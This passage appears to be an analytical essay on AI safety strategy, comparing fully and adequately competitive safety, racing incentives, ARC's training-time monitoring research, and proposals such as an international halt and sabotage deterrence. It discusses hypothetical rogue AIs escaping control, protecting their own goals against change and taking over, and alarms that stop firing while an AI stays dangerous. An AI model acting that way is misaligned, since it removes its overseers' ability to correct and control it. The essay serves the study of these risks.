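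Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has continued this line of work. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writing in a personal capacity hopes for aligned systems with "a manageable alignment tax", a looser phrase than Christiano's. The plan is to record the structures that form inside a model during training and use them to estimate how often it would do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in a test. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

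The plan would be impractical if these estimates took far more computation than running the model. ARC therefore works from the principle that, for any type of model, researchers can find a way to estimate average behaviour from the model's inner workings at least as well as by trying random inputs. It has a method that does better than trying random inputs for one simple type of neural network, averaged over random weights. Trained networks don't have random weights, and according to the post, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a model's structure into a better estimate.

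ARC has also run into an obstacle of the kind that Christiano hoped would be informative. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can practically learn anything from its code except which outputs it gives for which inputs. Inspecting a finished model would be hopeless if its weights were scrambled in this way. ARC's answer is to record the structures as they form during training. If the researchers are right that this is necessary, anyone who wants protection in the worst case will have to pay for monitoring throughout training instead of checking only the finished model.

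### Zero or a margin of safety

Uncertainty about a method's tax is a good reason for caution, but developers can handle it by adding a margin of safety, as engineers usually do for an uncertain load. Suppose careful developers can bear a tax of 20%, and estimates can be too low by a factor of four. They should then accept only methods with an estimated tax of 5% or less, but they have no reason to insist on zero.

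The margin has to be larger when researchers choose among many methods. The method with the lowest estimated tax probably looks that good partly because of error, so its actual tax will tend to be higher than they expect. Developers also don't know exactly how large a tax they can bear, since that depends on their rivals. Both points support Christiano's caution, but they only justify a larger margin.

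A margin is useful only when someone can put an upper limit on the error. That may be impossible for a method that forbids some technique, because nobody knows what the technique will eventually achieve. It is less of a problem for a method that requires extra computation or paid human raters, because developers can measure the added expense on existing models and track how it changes as the models grow, as Christiano recommends for the 1.01 or 101. His first premise therefore supports a target close to zero for methods that forbid a technique, and an ordinary margin for methods that add expense.

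Aiming so high also means rejecting methods that might have worked. ARC acknowledges on its website that its worst-case approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". A method could work on every neural network developers ever train and still fail in a far-fetched story, such as one where the AI predicts human behaviour by simulating atoms. Christiano deliberately accepts such stories because he doubts that a method that fails for simple kinds of thinking will succeed for complicated ones, and because he can test many more ideas this way than by experiment.

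A strict filter can also reject measures that would be valuable in combination. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers who will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and who choose measures by how much safety they gain for the usefulness they lose. If three measures reduced a system's usefulness by 2%, 3% and 5%, and each halved the remaining risk, a developer willing to give up 10% could use all three and cut the risk to an eighth. A developer who rejected every measure with a lasting loss of usefulness would use none of them. Redwood Research cautions that developers don't always choose the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost, so they may pass over even an effective measure that sacrifices little.

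*What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, points out another omission. Christiano wanted to align AI built with ordinary deep learning, and he contrasted this with trying to understand intelligence. The post argues that this contrast ruled out a promising combination of the two, using a better understanding of intelligence to align ordinary neural networks.

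The same post argues that OpenAI's alignment work differed little from what someone interested only in capability would have done. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. A safety method that improves the product has no tax, but it attracts developers who care only about the product. If it brings dangerous systems sooner, researchers have less time for the problems it doesn't solve. Christiano disputes part of this history, and thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good dialogue instead.

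He also never proposed that everyone work on the strict target. In 2021 he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and empirical research done at the same time.

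## The case that adequately competitive safety is enough

Christiano wants researchers to aim at fully competitive safety, but he doesn't claim that humans will lose control without it. Carlsmith thinks that a weaker standard is enough. His argument runs as follows:

1. The aim is to avoid a loss of control.
2. Safety is adequately competitive when the alignment tax is low enough, given the actual competition, that no loss of control results.
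3. Adequately competitive safety therefore achieves the aim, and nobody needs anything stricter.

The conclusion follows from the definition, so anyone who accepts the aim has to accept it too. But the weaker standard might be no easier to meet. If every race included a developer who skipped all safety work and whom nobody could stop, even a small safety tax could be too much. The disagreement is over how large a tax the world can bear. Carlsmith gives two reasons for hope. Most developers have their own reasons to be careful, and safe superintelligent AI could later help with the remaining problems.

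### Why rivals might be careful

Rogue AI threatens the people who build it as well as everyone else, so even an extremely incautious developer may change its behaviour if it gets better information about the risks, or if others share techniques that make caution easier. Suppose a developer is willing to delay a model by one month for safety, but the safety methods it knows take four. Better evidence of danger might persuade it to accept four months, and a shared technique might cut the delay to one.

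In his essay on paths and waystations, Carlsmith adds that developers can share tests for dangerous abilities and help protect the rest of the world against attacks by rogue AI. That protection is useful even if some developers stay careless.

How much a developer will give up for safety out of self-interest depends partly on what it expects the others to do. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. A country believes the risk of extinction is 50% if it gets there first and 60% if its rival does. If both go slowly, the risk falls to 10%, and the future is somewhere between the futures the two countries would choose.

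If the country expects its rival to rush, it should rush too, because winning means a lower risk and a future it prefers. But if it expects the rival to go slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does.

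Whether the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma depends on how each country values a future led by its rival. This example scores extinction as 0, a future led by the country itself as 1, and a future led by its rival as r. It assumes that going slowly together leads to a future halfway between 1 and r, and that the rival reasons the same way. If the rival goes slowly, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and going slowly is worth 0.9 × (1 + r)/2, so going slowly is better whenever r is above about 0.11. With these numbers, a country would hold back unless it thought a future led by its rival was nearly as bad as extinction.

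The result depends heavily on what the country believes about the risk. If it thought the risk was 1% whoever won and however fast they went, it would rush whenever r was below 1. It would also see no benefit in an agreement for both sides to slow down. Carlsmith acknowledges that some actors may be like this, and that their presence makes the situation worse than either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Better information is most useful against this kind of recklessness, because evidence could change the belief behind it.

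Even developers with accurate beliefs are likely to do too little about safety. In the model in *Safety and performance with competing managers*, each manager's spending on safety reduces the risk for everyone, so each can save money by relying on what the others spend. Self-interest still leads to some caution, but they all end up less safe than would be best for them as a group.

Competition can also encourage safety work directly. In an opinion article, *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that pressure to release new models has created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, since a model that ignores instructions is hard to sell. It is less reassuring for an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction, because customers would not see a fault until it was too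 late to fix.

Carlsmith's argument applies even if rivals are less careful than they should be. If a rival spends three months on safety when it should spend six, a careful developer still has three months more than it would have against a completely reckless rival.

### Help from safe superintelligence

If developers solve the alignment problem in Carlsmith's sense, at least one group will have superintelligent AI that it can use safely. That AI could design the next generation of AI, help deal with incautious developers, and improve coordination between governments. Carlsmith calls these "transition benefits" and cares about them more than any other benefit of superintelligence.

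Humans therefore don't have to work out now how to make far more powerful systems safe, let alone how to do it as cheaply as a reckless rival could build unsafe ones. They could leave those problems to AI systems much better suited to solving them. Those systems might not find a safe way to go further, but if they tried their hardest, humans working alone would not have done better.

Some help with safety might also come earlier, from AIs closer to human level. Carlsmith sees a case for concentrating on these systems, as long as they are capable enough to radically improve the safety situation. The safety tax would then have to be bearable only until they were ready.

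But the help could still come too late. Carlsmith mentions that a rogue AI might already be loose by the time a careful developer succeeds, or that the developer might have too little of the world's power relative to more reckless actors. If a developer got its first safe superintelligence three months before a reckless rival built an unsafe one, the safe AI would have only those months to find a much more competitive safety method and persuade the rival to use it, or to help build defences strong enough to contain the rival's system. With three years, it could try several approaches, and its owners could check its work.

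The AI helpers must also be willing to make their successors safe, even if they don't fully share human values. If one generation lacks this motivation and nobody notices, its work on the next generation could make the problem worse. Relying on AI help lowers the standard humans have to meet by themselves, but it makes a serious mistake in the first generation much more harmful.

### Whether the standard only restates the goal

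One could object that "low enough to avoid a loss of control" is empty advice, like telling an engineer to make a bridge "strong enough not to collapse".

However, planners can use the definition to see what could substitute for a lower safety tax. A race to build AI can be safer because this tax is lower, because the careful developer is further ahead, because its rivals are more cautious, or because an agreement makes them wait.

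In a simple race with a single delay, this exchange is easy to write down. Let T be the time the careful developer spends on safety and L its lead. Let C be the time its rival chooses to spend on safety, and A the extra time that an agreement makes the rival wait. The careful developer can do its own safety work during that wait, so it stays ahead as long as

T < L + C + A.

If T is 12 months and L is three, the careful developer ends up nine months behind a reckless rival. But if the rival voluntarily spends four months on safety and an agreement adds another six, the right-hand side is 13 months and the careful developer stays one month ahead. Fully competitive safety would have to work without a cautious rival, an agreement, or using up a lead, so it requires T to be close to zero.

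Staying ahead of rivals doesn't guarantee that a developer's safety methods are adequately competitive, since a rival's AI can still go rogue. But the choice of standard affects where people put their effort. Under the fully competitive standard, only methods that slow development less count as progress. The adequate standard also recognizes other kinds of progress, because an extra month of lead or of caution from a rival can help as much as cutting a month from the delay that safety adds.

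The objection still has some force. Two people can agree on the definition but disagree completely about whether a 12-month delay is acceptable, because one expects rivals to be careful and the other doesn't. To settle that, they would need evidence about the rivals, which the definition doesn't provide.

### Judging a tax in advance

A developer could also meet the standard by luck, if it released a system after almost no testing and the system never went rogue. That is acceptable in a definition of success, though a developer can't plan on being lucky. In his 2024 notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, Carlsmith accepts that luck can count as success. He doesn't think developers should aim to prove or guarantee safety, though he describes verification as important in several ways.

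For planning, the standard works better as a limit on probability. Given the safety tax and the competitive landscape, the probability of a loss of control within a stated period must be below a chosen bound. A developer whose release was too dangerous would then fail the standard even if nothing went wrong, and a developer that met the standard could still lose control.

Carlsmith's framework suits this version. It separates the "problem profile" (technical facts that nobody controls) from the "competence profile" (the range of such problems that civilisation would survive). The total probability of failure is the sum, over all problem profiles, of each profile's probability multiplied by the chance of failing on it.

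Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment has a 50% chance of being easy, a 30% chance of being moderately hard, and a 20% chance of being very hard. Given today's methods and rivals, the chance of losing control is 2%, 10% and 80% respectively. The total is

0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 80% = 20%.

Four times out of five, people would look back and conclude that the tax had been low enough. A planner who accepts at most a 5% risk would still have rejected that tax beforehand. Improvement would help most in the very hard case. Halving the risk there lowers the total to 12%, while removing all the risk from the easy case lowers it only to 19%.

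*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives estimates of this kind for real strategies. It puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under a plan in which strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work, and at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Of these two, only the cooperative plan would meet a bound of 10%. Because the plans differ in both effort and available time, the gap doesn't show how much of the risk comes from competition alone.

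Someone also has to choose the bound, and the lowest one isn't necessarily the best. Carlsmith points out that during a delay, people keep dying of other causes and civilisation stays exposed to other catastrophes that safe superintelligence might prevent. He uses rates of 0.75% a year for individual deaths and 0.1% a year for existential catastrophes unrelated to AI. In simple models, another year of delay is worth it if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on whose interests count most.

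If another year of work would cut the risk from 20% to 15%, waiting is clearly worth it, both for someone who counts only the deaths of people alive now and for someone who cares mainly about the survival of civilisation. If it would cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%, waiting is worth it only for the latter. Once the risk is below 0.1%, no further reduction could justify a full year's delay for either. Demanding near-certainty before anyone proceeds could therefore do harm, though by the same figures, years of delay are worth it while the risk is high and falling quickly.

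The competitive landscape can also change in response to the safety tax, because rivals may change their own spending when one developer spends more on safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model in which competitors divide their spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. A planner who assumes that rivals will stay as cautious as they are today could badly misjudge the chance of a disaster.

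The probabilistic version brings back Christiano's worry about wishful thinking, because a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to estimate a low risk. Outside experts could make the estimate instead, but they would still have to guess how an unfamiliar technology will behave and how rivals will react. The strict standard requires fewer guesses about rivals, which its supporters can reasonably count as an advantage.

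### How long control has to last

A probability of losing control also has to be stated for a specific period. A 1% chance each year adds up to about 3% over three years, 26% over thirty, and virtual certainty over a thousand. To stay below 5% for thirty years, the yearly risk would have to average about 0.17%. If people had to keep control forever, no constant yearly risk above zero would be low enough. The risk would have to keep falling, for example by starting at 1% and halving each year, which would keep the total below 2%.

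The shortest reasonable period ends with the first safe superintelligence. This fits Carlsmith's account of solving the alignment problem, which doesn't require safety even in the near term. But with this period, a tax would count as adequate even in a race where a reckless developer's AI had already escaped and was about to take over. The period makes sense only if the safe superintelligence is almost sure to help in time.

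Keeping control forever would be much more demanding, and Carlsmith thinks that aiming for it is trying to "grip too hard". In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), he says that over the very long run, competition might favour AIs that want power and growth for their own sake. Preventing this might require enforced limits on reproduction, technological progress and the build-up of military power. He finds such limits frightening, partly because the people in charge of them could become tyrants, but he also thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of this kind of constraint.

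"Some decades" avoids both problems, but there is little reason to choose any particular number of decades. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about waystations suggests a more useful end point, called an "endgame". The world reaches an endgame once AI poses almost no existential risk and will stay that safe at least until people have had time to plan the future carefully. Safety would then have to stay adequately competitive until the world reached an endgame, however long that took.

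This reading keeps Carlsmith's idea of handing harder problems to later helpers, but it doesn't assume that the handover succeeds. It also makes his standard harder to meet than it first appears, because the longer the wait, the more likely it is that leads will run out, agreements will lapse and a new reckless developer will appear. If the endgame is many decades away, a tax may need to be nearly as low as fully competitive safety would require.

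### Developers who don't care about alignment

Some developers might not be open to persuasion. Carlsmith's claim about incentives excludes actors who simply want to build the most powerful systems possible, whatever those systems value, and better information about the danger would not change their minds.

He replies that the AIs such actors build may be more cautious than the actors themselves, because an AI with its own goals has a reason to make sure its successors share them. Extreme indifference would last only if each generation of AI also didn't care what the next one wanted. He suggests that only a fairly specific set of motivations would produce this indifference, so preserving them from one generation to the next could itself be a difficult alignment problem.

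Suppose a reckless company builds an AI that cares only about solving mathematical problems, and the AI goes rogue. Before building a more powerful successor, the AI spends a year making sure that the successor will care about mathematics too. Careful developers gain a year because the rogue AI now faces an alignment tax of its own. But the AI is protecting its own goals rather than human ones, and it could already have taken control of whatever it needed. It might also avoid the delay for a while by running more copies of itself instead of designing a successor.

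The reply is stronger as a prediction about many generations of AI, but Carlsmith's later talk provides evidence against that prediction. According to *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, AIs that care less about whether their successors' values change can save the resources that others spend on preventing such changes. Even if this indifference is rare at first, competition might make it more common.

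Whether indifferent AIs gain ground on careful ones depends on how reliably indifference passes from one generation to the next. Suppose indifferent AIs grow 10% more in each generation than careful ones, and a fraction q of their successors are also indifferent. They gain ground only if 1.1 × q is greater than 1, so q has to be above about 91%. If indifference is as fragile as Carlsmith suggests, q could easily be lower, and they would lose ground. But if indifference let them grow twice as fast as careful AIs, q would only have to be above 50%.

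AIs that value growth for its own sake might pass this test easily, because they would be content with whichever successor grew fastest. Carlsmith also points out in his talk that others can't make a deal with them to stop a wasteful race, because they want the race. A commenter on the talk estimates that taking no precautions against such AIs would lose about 20% of the expected value of the future, and thinks that serious precautions are necessary if combat in space doesn't sufficiently favour the defender.

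These concerns matter mostly if control has to last forever. Over a few decades, the first reckless project is the more pressing danger, and the difficulty of preserving indifference does little to prevent it. Whether adequately competitive safety is enough then depends on whether careful actors can stop that project or survive it.

### Four cases

Hypothetical cases show how much the two standards can differ. In each case, the question is whether humans keep control long enough to reach an endgame.

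| Situation | Fully competitive? | Adequately competitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is costly, but the careful developer has a two-year lead | No | Yes, if it uses the lead well |
| Safety is costly, but a treaty makes everyone wait | No | Yes, while the treaty holds |
| Safety is free, but a rival ignores it | Yes | Only if others can contain the rival's AI |
| Safety is cheap, but one reckless actor can destroy the rest | Yes, if it is cheap enough | No, unless someone stops every such actor |

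Suppose making the first superintelligence safe adds a year to its development, and the only rival is reckless and two years behind. The safety method isn't fully competitive, because a reckless rival that started even would finish a year sooner. With a two-year lead, though, the careful developer finishes safely with a year left over. It has to use that year to remove the danger from the rival, perhaps by having its AI develop a safety method that causes much less delay and that the rival is willing to adopt. Otherwise, the rival will build an unsafe superintelligence when the year ends.

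Carlsmith calls this strategy "burning a lead" and warns that a developer has only as much time as its lead provides. If every developer races to get a lead to burn, the winner's lead may be short. A two-year lead would also be far longer than the few months that usually separate the leading American companies.

The developer also has to choose when to use its lead. It could stop as soon as it was no longer sure of controlling a smarter AI. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* argues that, in one of its scenarios, developers would probably reduce the overall risk by going somewhat further. They would accept some danger at that stage to have more time later, when they prepare to hand work over to AI. Whether a year of safety work is adequate could therefore depend on when the developer does it.

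Under a treaty, safety methods with an even larger tax can be adequately competitive. Suppose safety work triples the time needed to build each new system, but everyone who could build one has agreed to do the same work and keeps the agreement. Then nobody falls behind by being careful. The delay still matters, because the benefits of AI arrive later and other risks continue in the meantime.

If the treaty fails, the same safety method is no longer adequately competitive. Carlsmith also thinks the safety requirements under such a treaty might have to change if unapproved projects start to catch up. Requiring three years of testing could be sensible when no secret project is within five years of success. If one is a year away, a shorter and less thorough programme might result in lower total risk.

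A treaty can also become harder to replace. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines events and changes in AI development that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI later, even if they wanted to. A developer that chose an expensive method because it expected governments to step in could find that governments no longer had the means to do so.

Full competitiveness is not always harder to achieve than adequate competitiveness. Suppose a safety technique works up to the limits of technology and has no safety tax, meaning developers lose nothing by using it. A rival still refuses to use it because its leaders don't believe that AI can go rogue. The technique is fully competitive, since a careful developer can use it and keep pace with anyone. But if the rival's AI goes rogue and defeats everyone else, humans lose control, so safety was not adequately competitive. A lower safety tax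 could not have prevented this, because the tax was already zero.

This complicates Carlsmith's description of fully competitive safety as the limiting version of the adequate standard. A fully competitive method puts its users at no competitive disadvantage, but that doesn't guarantee that everyone will use it. His point about information is especially relevant here, because the rival would lose nothing by changing its mind. If it won't, the result depends on the careful developers' combined power and on whether attacking with AI is easier than defending.

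The last situation is worse because persuasion would have to work on everyone. Carlsmith imagines a breakthrough that lets anybody turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence, in a world where any such system could easily take over. If a million people knew how to do this, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying it in a given year, the chance that at least one would try that year is about 63%. A safety method would make almost no difference, whether it added 1% to the cost or nothing.

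Carlsmith doesn't want planners to concentrate on this scenario, because trying to guarantee safety in it could lead them to favour a highly coercive and centralised world government. He prefers to spend effort wherever it most reduces overall risk. But he also finds it disturbingly plausible that the alignment problem is extremely hard, and thinks it is well worth improving humanity's chances in case it is.

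## The case for slowing the competition instead

If alignment is very hard, researchers may never find a safety method that developers can use without losing a close race. People who expect this want careful developers to have a much longer lead, or want everyone to stop building the most dangerous systems until safety work catches up. Either change could make a safety method adequately competitive even if it put the developers using it at a large disadvantage.

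### Why safety might always take longer

Yudkowsky (2017) estimates how much time alignment adds in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person can.) He compares two projects with the same ideas and computing power. One takes every possible shortcut and builds an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of success. He claims the careful project will normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. It would therefore normally need at least three years if the reckless project needed two, and at least twelve if the reckless project needed ten.

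Much of his evidence comes from other kinds of engineering. NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects, at 100 times the usual cost per line. Rockets would be far cheaper if explosions were acceptable. Surgeons could work faster on large plants if they were allowed to kill a tenth of them.

He expects similar burdens in AI. A careful team might have to keep its code off rented computers whose owners it doesn't trust, and build a second AI to inspect the first. Because the team can't know which part will fail, it also has to build every part to a higher standard than most turn out to need.

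These comparisons are better evidence for some delay than for a delay of 50%. Yudkowsky chose them, and he could have chosen seat belts instead, which add very little to the cost of a car. Few real rivals cut every possible corner, either. But his careful project needs only slightly better than a one-in-four chance of success, and a team that wanted a 95% chance would presumably take longer.

*Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a list from July 2017, describes how safety work might use up a leading team's time. An imaginary company could have its AI rapidly improving itself within a year if it ignored the consequences. Its programmers want an alarm that goes off when the AI thinks about something forbidden, but the AI's thoughts are scattered across so many parts that they have to redesign it first. When they try to stop it from thinking about geopolitics,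 it stops thinking altogether, because some essential part was using questions about geopolitics to manage the AI's internal resources. Fixing such a problem could take months. Hiding the symptoms would be quicker, but then the alarms could stop going off while the AI was still dangerous.

Some of the examples are out of date. One on the list is a system that can't put its questions into words people understand, but today's chatbots do this easily. Thoughts that programmers can't read are still a problem, as ARC's research shows.

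A later note at the top of the list says that a careful group may need more than a year's lead, far more than the leading American companies usually have. The list also suggests that the real difficulty may be more basic. A team might discover that its AI wants to kill everyone and have no idea how to change that. A year's lead would then be useful mainly for persuading everyone else to stop.

### Which plans can bear a high cost

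How much delay or lost capability a team can afford depends on what it plans to do with its AI. Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, compared five plans that he had heard from researchers. His ratings, which are personal judgements, include these:

| Plan | Lead needed | Tolerates lost capability? | Assumes strong global coordination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton: an AI takes over the world and runs it by human values | High | Yes | No |
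| Pivotal tool: a limited AI does one decisive task, then stops | High | Yes | No |
| Obedient contender: an AI competes on its user's behalf in an open market | None | No | No |
| Interim improver: limited AIs make life better while safety research continues | None | Yes | Yes |
| Research assistant: AIs help a project extend a small lead | Low | Some | No |

A singleton can be less capable than an unsafe AI would have been, as long as it arrives first and can then prevent rivals from appearing. The same is true of a pivotal tool, whose one task might be to disable every competing project. But a company that did this would make enemies of many governments, all of which would want to seize the tool.

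The obedient contender doesn't need to be built first, but it has to keep competing with unaligned AIs for resources and influence. Any lasting loss of capability would leave its users with a smaller share of the future, so this plan needs safety that is close to fully competitive. The interim improver might cure diseases while still far from the limits of the technology, but it can be that weak only because governments stop anyone from building something stronger.

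Each of the five plans therefore needs a lead over competitors, global coordination, or safety methods that sacrifice no capability. If safety methods continue to sacrifice substantial capability and leads stay short, the plans will have to rely on coordination.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a version of the interim plan in which developers would give up on AI that combines generality, autonomy and high capability, and build more limited tools instead. Carlsmith agrees that such tools might provide many of the same benefits, but expects them to involve more sacrifice than Aguirre hopes. A greater sacrifice would make breaking the rules more tempting.

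### An internationally verified halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants to make this kind of coordination possible. In its agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), it asks countries to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Countries could build it before they agreed on how dangerous AI is, because the same powers would also help against terrorism. Using it later would impose a worldwide "Halt" on dangerous training and deployment.

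The agenda describes three stages. First, governments deal with any emergency, such as an AI that has escaped from its developer's computers. A pause of months to years then gives them time to design a lasting system. Finally, a moratorium gives researchers time to learn how to build advanced AI safely, which MIRI thinks may take decades.

Enforcement would rely heavily on chips. As Carlsmith explains, a small number of companies control the supply of the most advanced AI chips, and the largest data centres need a lot of power and infrastructure. Inspectors could visit those data centres, and manufacturers could make chips that report their location or connect only to approved chips.

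MIRI's agenda rates the risk of losing control as low under a halt, medium if countries restrain one another by threatening sabotage, and high under either today's light regulation or an American national project that races for dominance. These ratings follow mainly from how the agenda describes each scenario, so the low rating assumes that the halt works. The agenda also lists "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks.

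In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that countries would keep a voluntary moratorium. The abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, are ones that militaries want. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of secretly continuing, and so would continue too. MIRI's proposed halt includes verification and enforcement, so this objection applies to it only if those fail.

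MIRI cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a partial precedent for an international agreement to restrict AI development, but Carlsmith notes that the treaty had no effective verification and that the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for many years. MIRI also admits that most earlier bans covered technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will probably be extremely useful up to the point where development has to stop.

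AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* criticizes people who dismiss coordination without examining it. Some of them think they might build a machine powerful enough to remake the world, yet consider it delusional to hope for an agreement among many people. This inconsistency is a good reason to investigate slowing down, but it doesn't make an agreement more likely to hold.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

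Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on threats instead of trust. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to build AI that could dominate other countries or escape control, its rivals would sabotage the project, so each country would have less reason to try.

The rivals would start with spying. If that revealed a threatening project, they could secretly tamper with its training data or make its chips fail more often, so that the finished model performed worse than its makers expected. Next they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. They could then bomb the data centre and, finally, threaten targets unrelated to AI.

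The paper argues that countries could not easily protect their data centres from attack. Nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. To keep the standoff stable, governments would agree not to fortify their data centres, would put them far from cities, and would accept inspections so that rivals didn't attack ordinary AI services by mistake.

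Deterrence of this kind slows careful projects as well as reckless ones. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a rival's superintelligence threatens a country's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it. A government that could prove its AI was perfectly safe would still face sabotage if the AI gave it overwhelming power. The threat of sabotage therefore gives governments little extra reason to do safety research, though it might allow more time for it. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

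According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, countries also have to be able to see a rival's project and disable it before the rival gains a decisive advantage. They probably can while training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that may change. The agenda rates the risk of war under this arrangement as high. It adds that keeping projects visible might take so much coordination that countries would end up with something like an off switch anyway. Carlsmith thinks the arrangement looks dangerously unstable, because a country might develop good defences against sabotage. But he considers it a serious advantage that the arrangement could arise from existing rivalries without a central authority.

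### Keeping model weights from reckless actors

A lead is of little use if a rival can steal the finished model. The model's weights are data, so someone who copies them avoids the cost of training. A year's lead could disappear in a day, and the thief could then train the model further without any safety measures.

In its agenda, MIRI expects companies to build advanced AI before they can keep foreign governments from stealing it. Theft would bring more competitors to the frontier and make a pause harder to coordinate. Both MIRI and Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want much stronger security, which involves fixing software flaws and guarding against employees who might leak the weights. Developers also have to protect their algorithms, since a rival that learns how a model works can build its own version sooner.

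Security preserves a lead without slowing anyone's own research, so one company or country can more easily adopt it alone. But it conflicts with deterrence, which, as MIRI points out, needs security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to get in.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026) weighs the wider case for slowing down. He works at Anthropic but writes that he is speaking only for himself. He argues that safety work takes time, and that if developers have too little time for it before some stage of AI development, humanity will be destroyed. AI systems can do much of that work faster than people, but they also need time. In his view, anyone who accepts that developers could realistically run short of time, and still opposes any significant slowdown, is in effect planning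 for humanity to die if that happens.

Besides burning its lead, a single developer can restrain itself by dropping out of the race and sharing its safety research with those who remain. Carlsmith doubts that either is enough, because other developers keep going. He is more hopeful about regulation within one country. Before taking a dangerous step, a developer would have to give a neutral regulator a detailed argument that it was safe. The regulator would keep the developer's secrets, and companies could go on competing, much as aircraft makers do.

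Carlsmith also wants any system of restraint to let development continue once it is safe. He would rather have standards that apply again at each new level of capability than a single long pause. MIRI largely leaves open how development would resume. Carlsmith thinks countries are less likely to join a halt without a serious plan for ending it, though he accepts that a simpler ban might be worthwhile if the danger were extreme.

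Rival countries would find it harder to permit an AI system than to forbid one. International inspectors might need to see an American system's algorithms to judge whether it was safe. If any inspector might be working for China, the United States would assume that the algorithms would leak, and a secret Chinese project could then use them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors, which would examine a project on site and report only whether it complies, but they describe the idea as speculative.

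Carlsmith argues that political will for an international agreement could change drastically once AI starts to transform people's lives, though he acknowledges that many people consider such an agreement hopeless. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who note that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War and spent about six trillion dollars in today's money. This shows how much effort countries can make against a threat they recognise. It is weaker evidence that rivals would cooperate, because the Allies were fighting a common enemy.

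### How long restraint could last

Even with an agreement in place, better algorithms would gradually undermine limits on chips. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Suppose the leading developers stop, and a secret project has a fraction c of their computing power. It reaches their level after about

8 × log₂(1/c) months.

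A project with 10% of the computing power would take about 27 months, and one with 1% about 53 months. The 95% range for each halving of the computing power needed is 5 to 14 months, so the project with 10% could take from about 17 to 47 months. Progress might slow during a halt because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, though AI that did research could speed it up again.

Governments would find it much harder to detect research on algorithms than large data centres. Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident nobody was doing such research would require surveillance that is frightening in itself. He guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer, but he is much more doubtful about decades. If the computing power needed to match a given level of AI kept halving at the same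 rate for 20 years, which nobody should count on, a secret project could match the most advanced AI from before the halt with about a billionth of its computing power.

The time needed depends on how people use it. Yudkowsky and Soares want to use a halt to make human researchers more intelligent so that they can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most versions of this to take more than a decade, because brains develop and work slowly. He prefers to use the time for alignment research by trustworthy AI systems, which might make enough progress in a few years.

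### What restraint could make worse

Carlsmith worries most that restraint could concentrate power. A national regulator can approve an AI system without controlling it, but no neutral body could easily do the same for rival great powers. An effective international system might therefore put all advanced development into one project, or depend on one country with enough military power to impose limits on the rest.

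MIRI replies that a treaty with the same rules for every member would be less open to abuse than a halt imposed by the winner of an AI race. Carlsmith adds that an unrestrained race can also concentrate power, and that rules could expire automatically or divide oversight among several independent bodies. He doesn't claim to know whether racing or restraint would concentrate power more. He also warns that a pause may help with alignment, since researchers seldom lose knowledge while they wait, and still worsen the concentration of power, because governments can become more authoritarian in the meantime.

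Restraint could also help authoritarian countries catch up. Democracies might regulate their own companies while their rivals did not, or reveal algorithms during inspections. An agreement could in principle stop every country at its current level, but any process for allowing further development might still require the leader to share its secrets. How much this matters depends partly on how likely it is that anyone could control superintelligence. If control is fairly likely, the winner's politics matter a great deal, whereas it would make little difference which country built superintelligence first if nobody could control it. Carlsmith thinks some people in AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that the winner's politics could matter this much.

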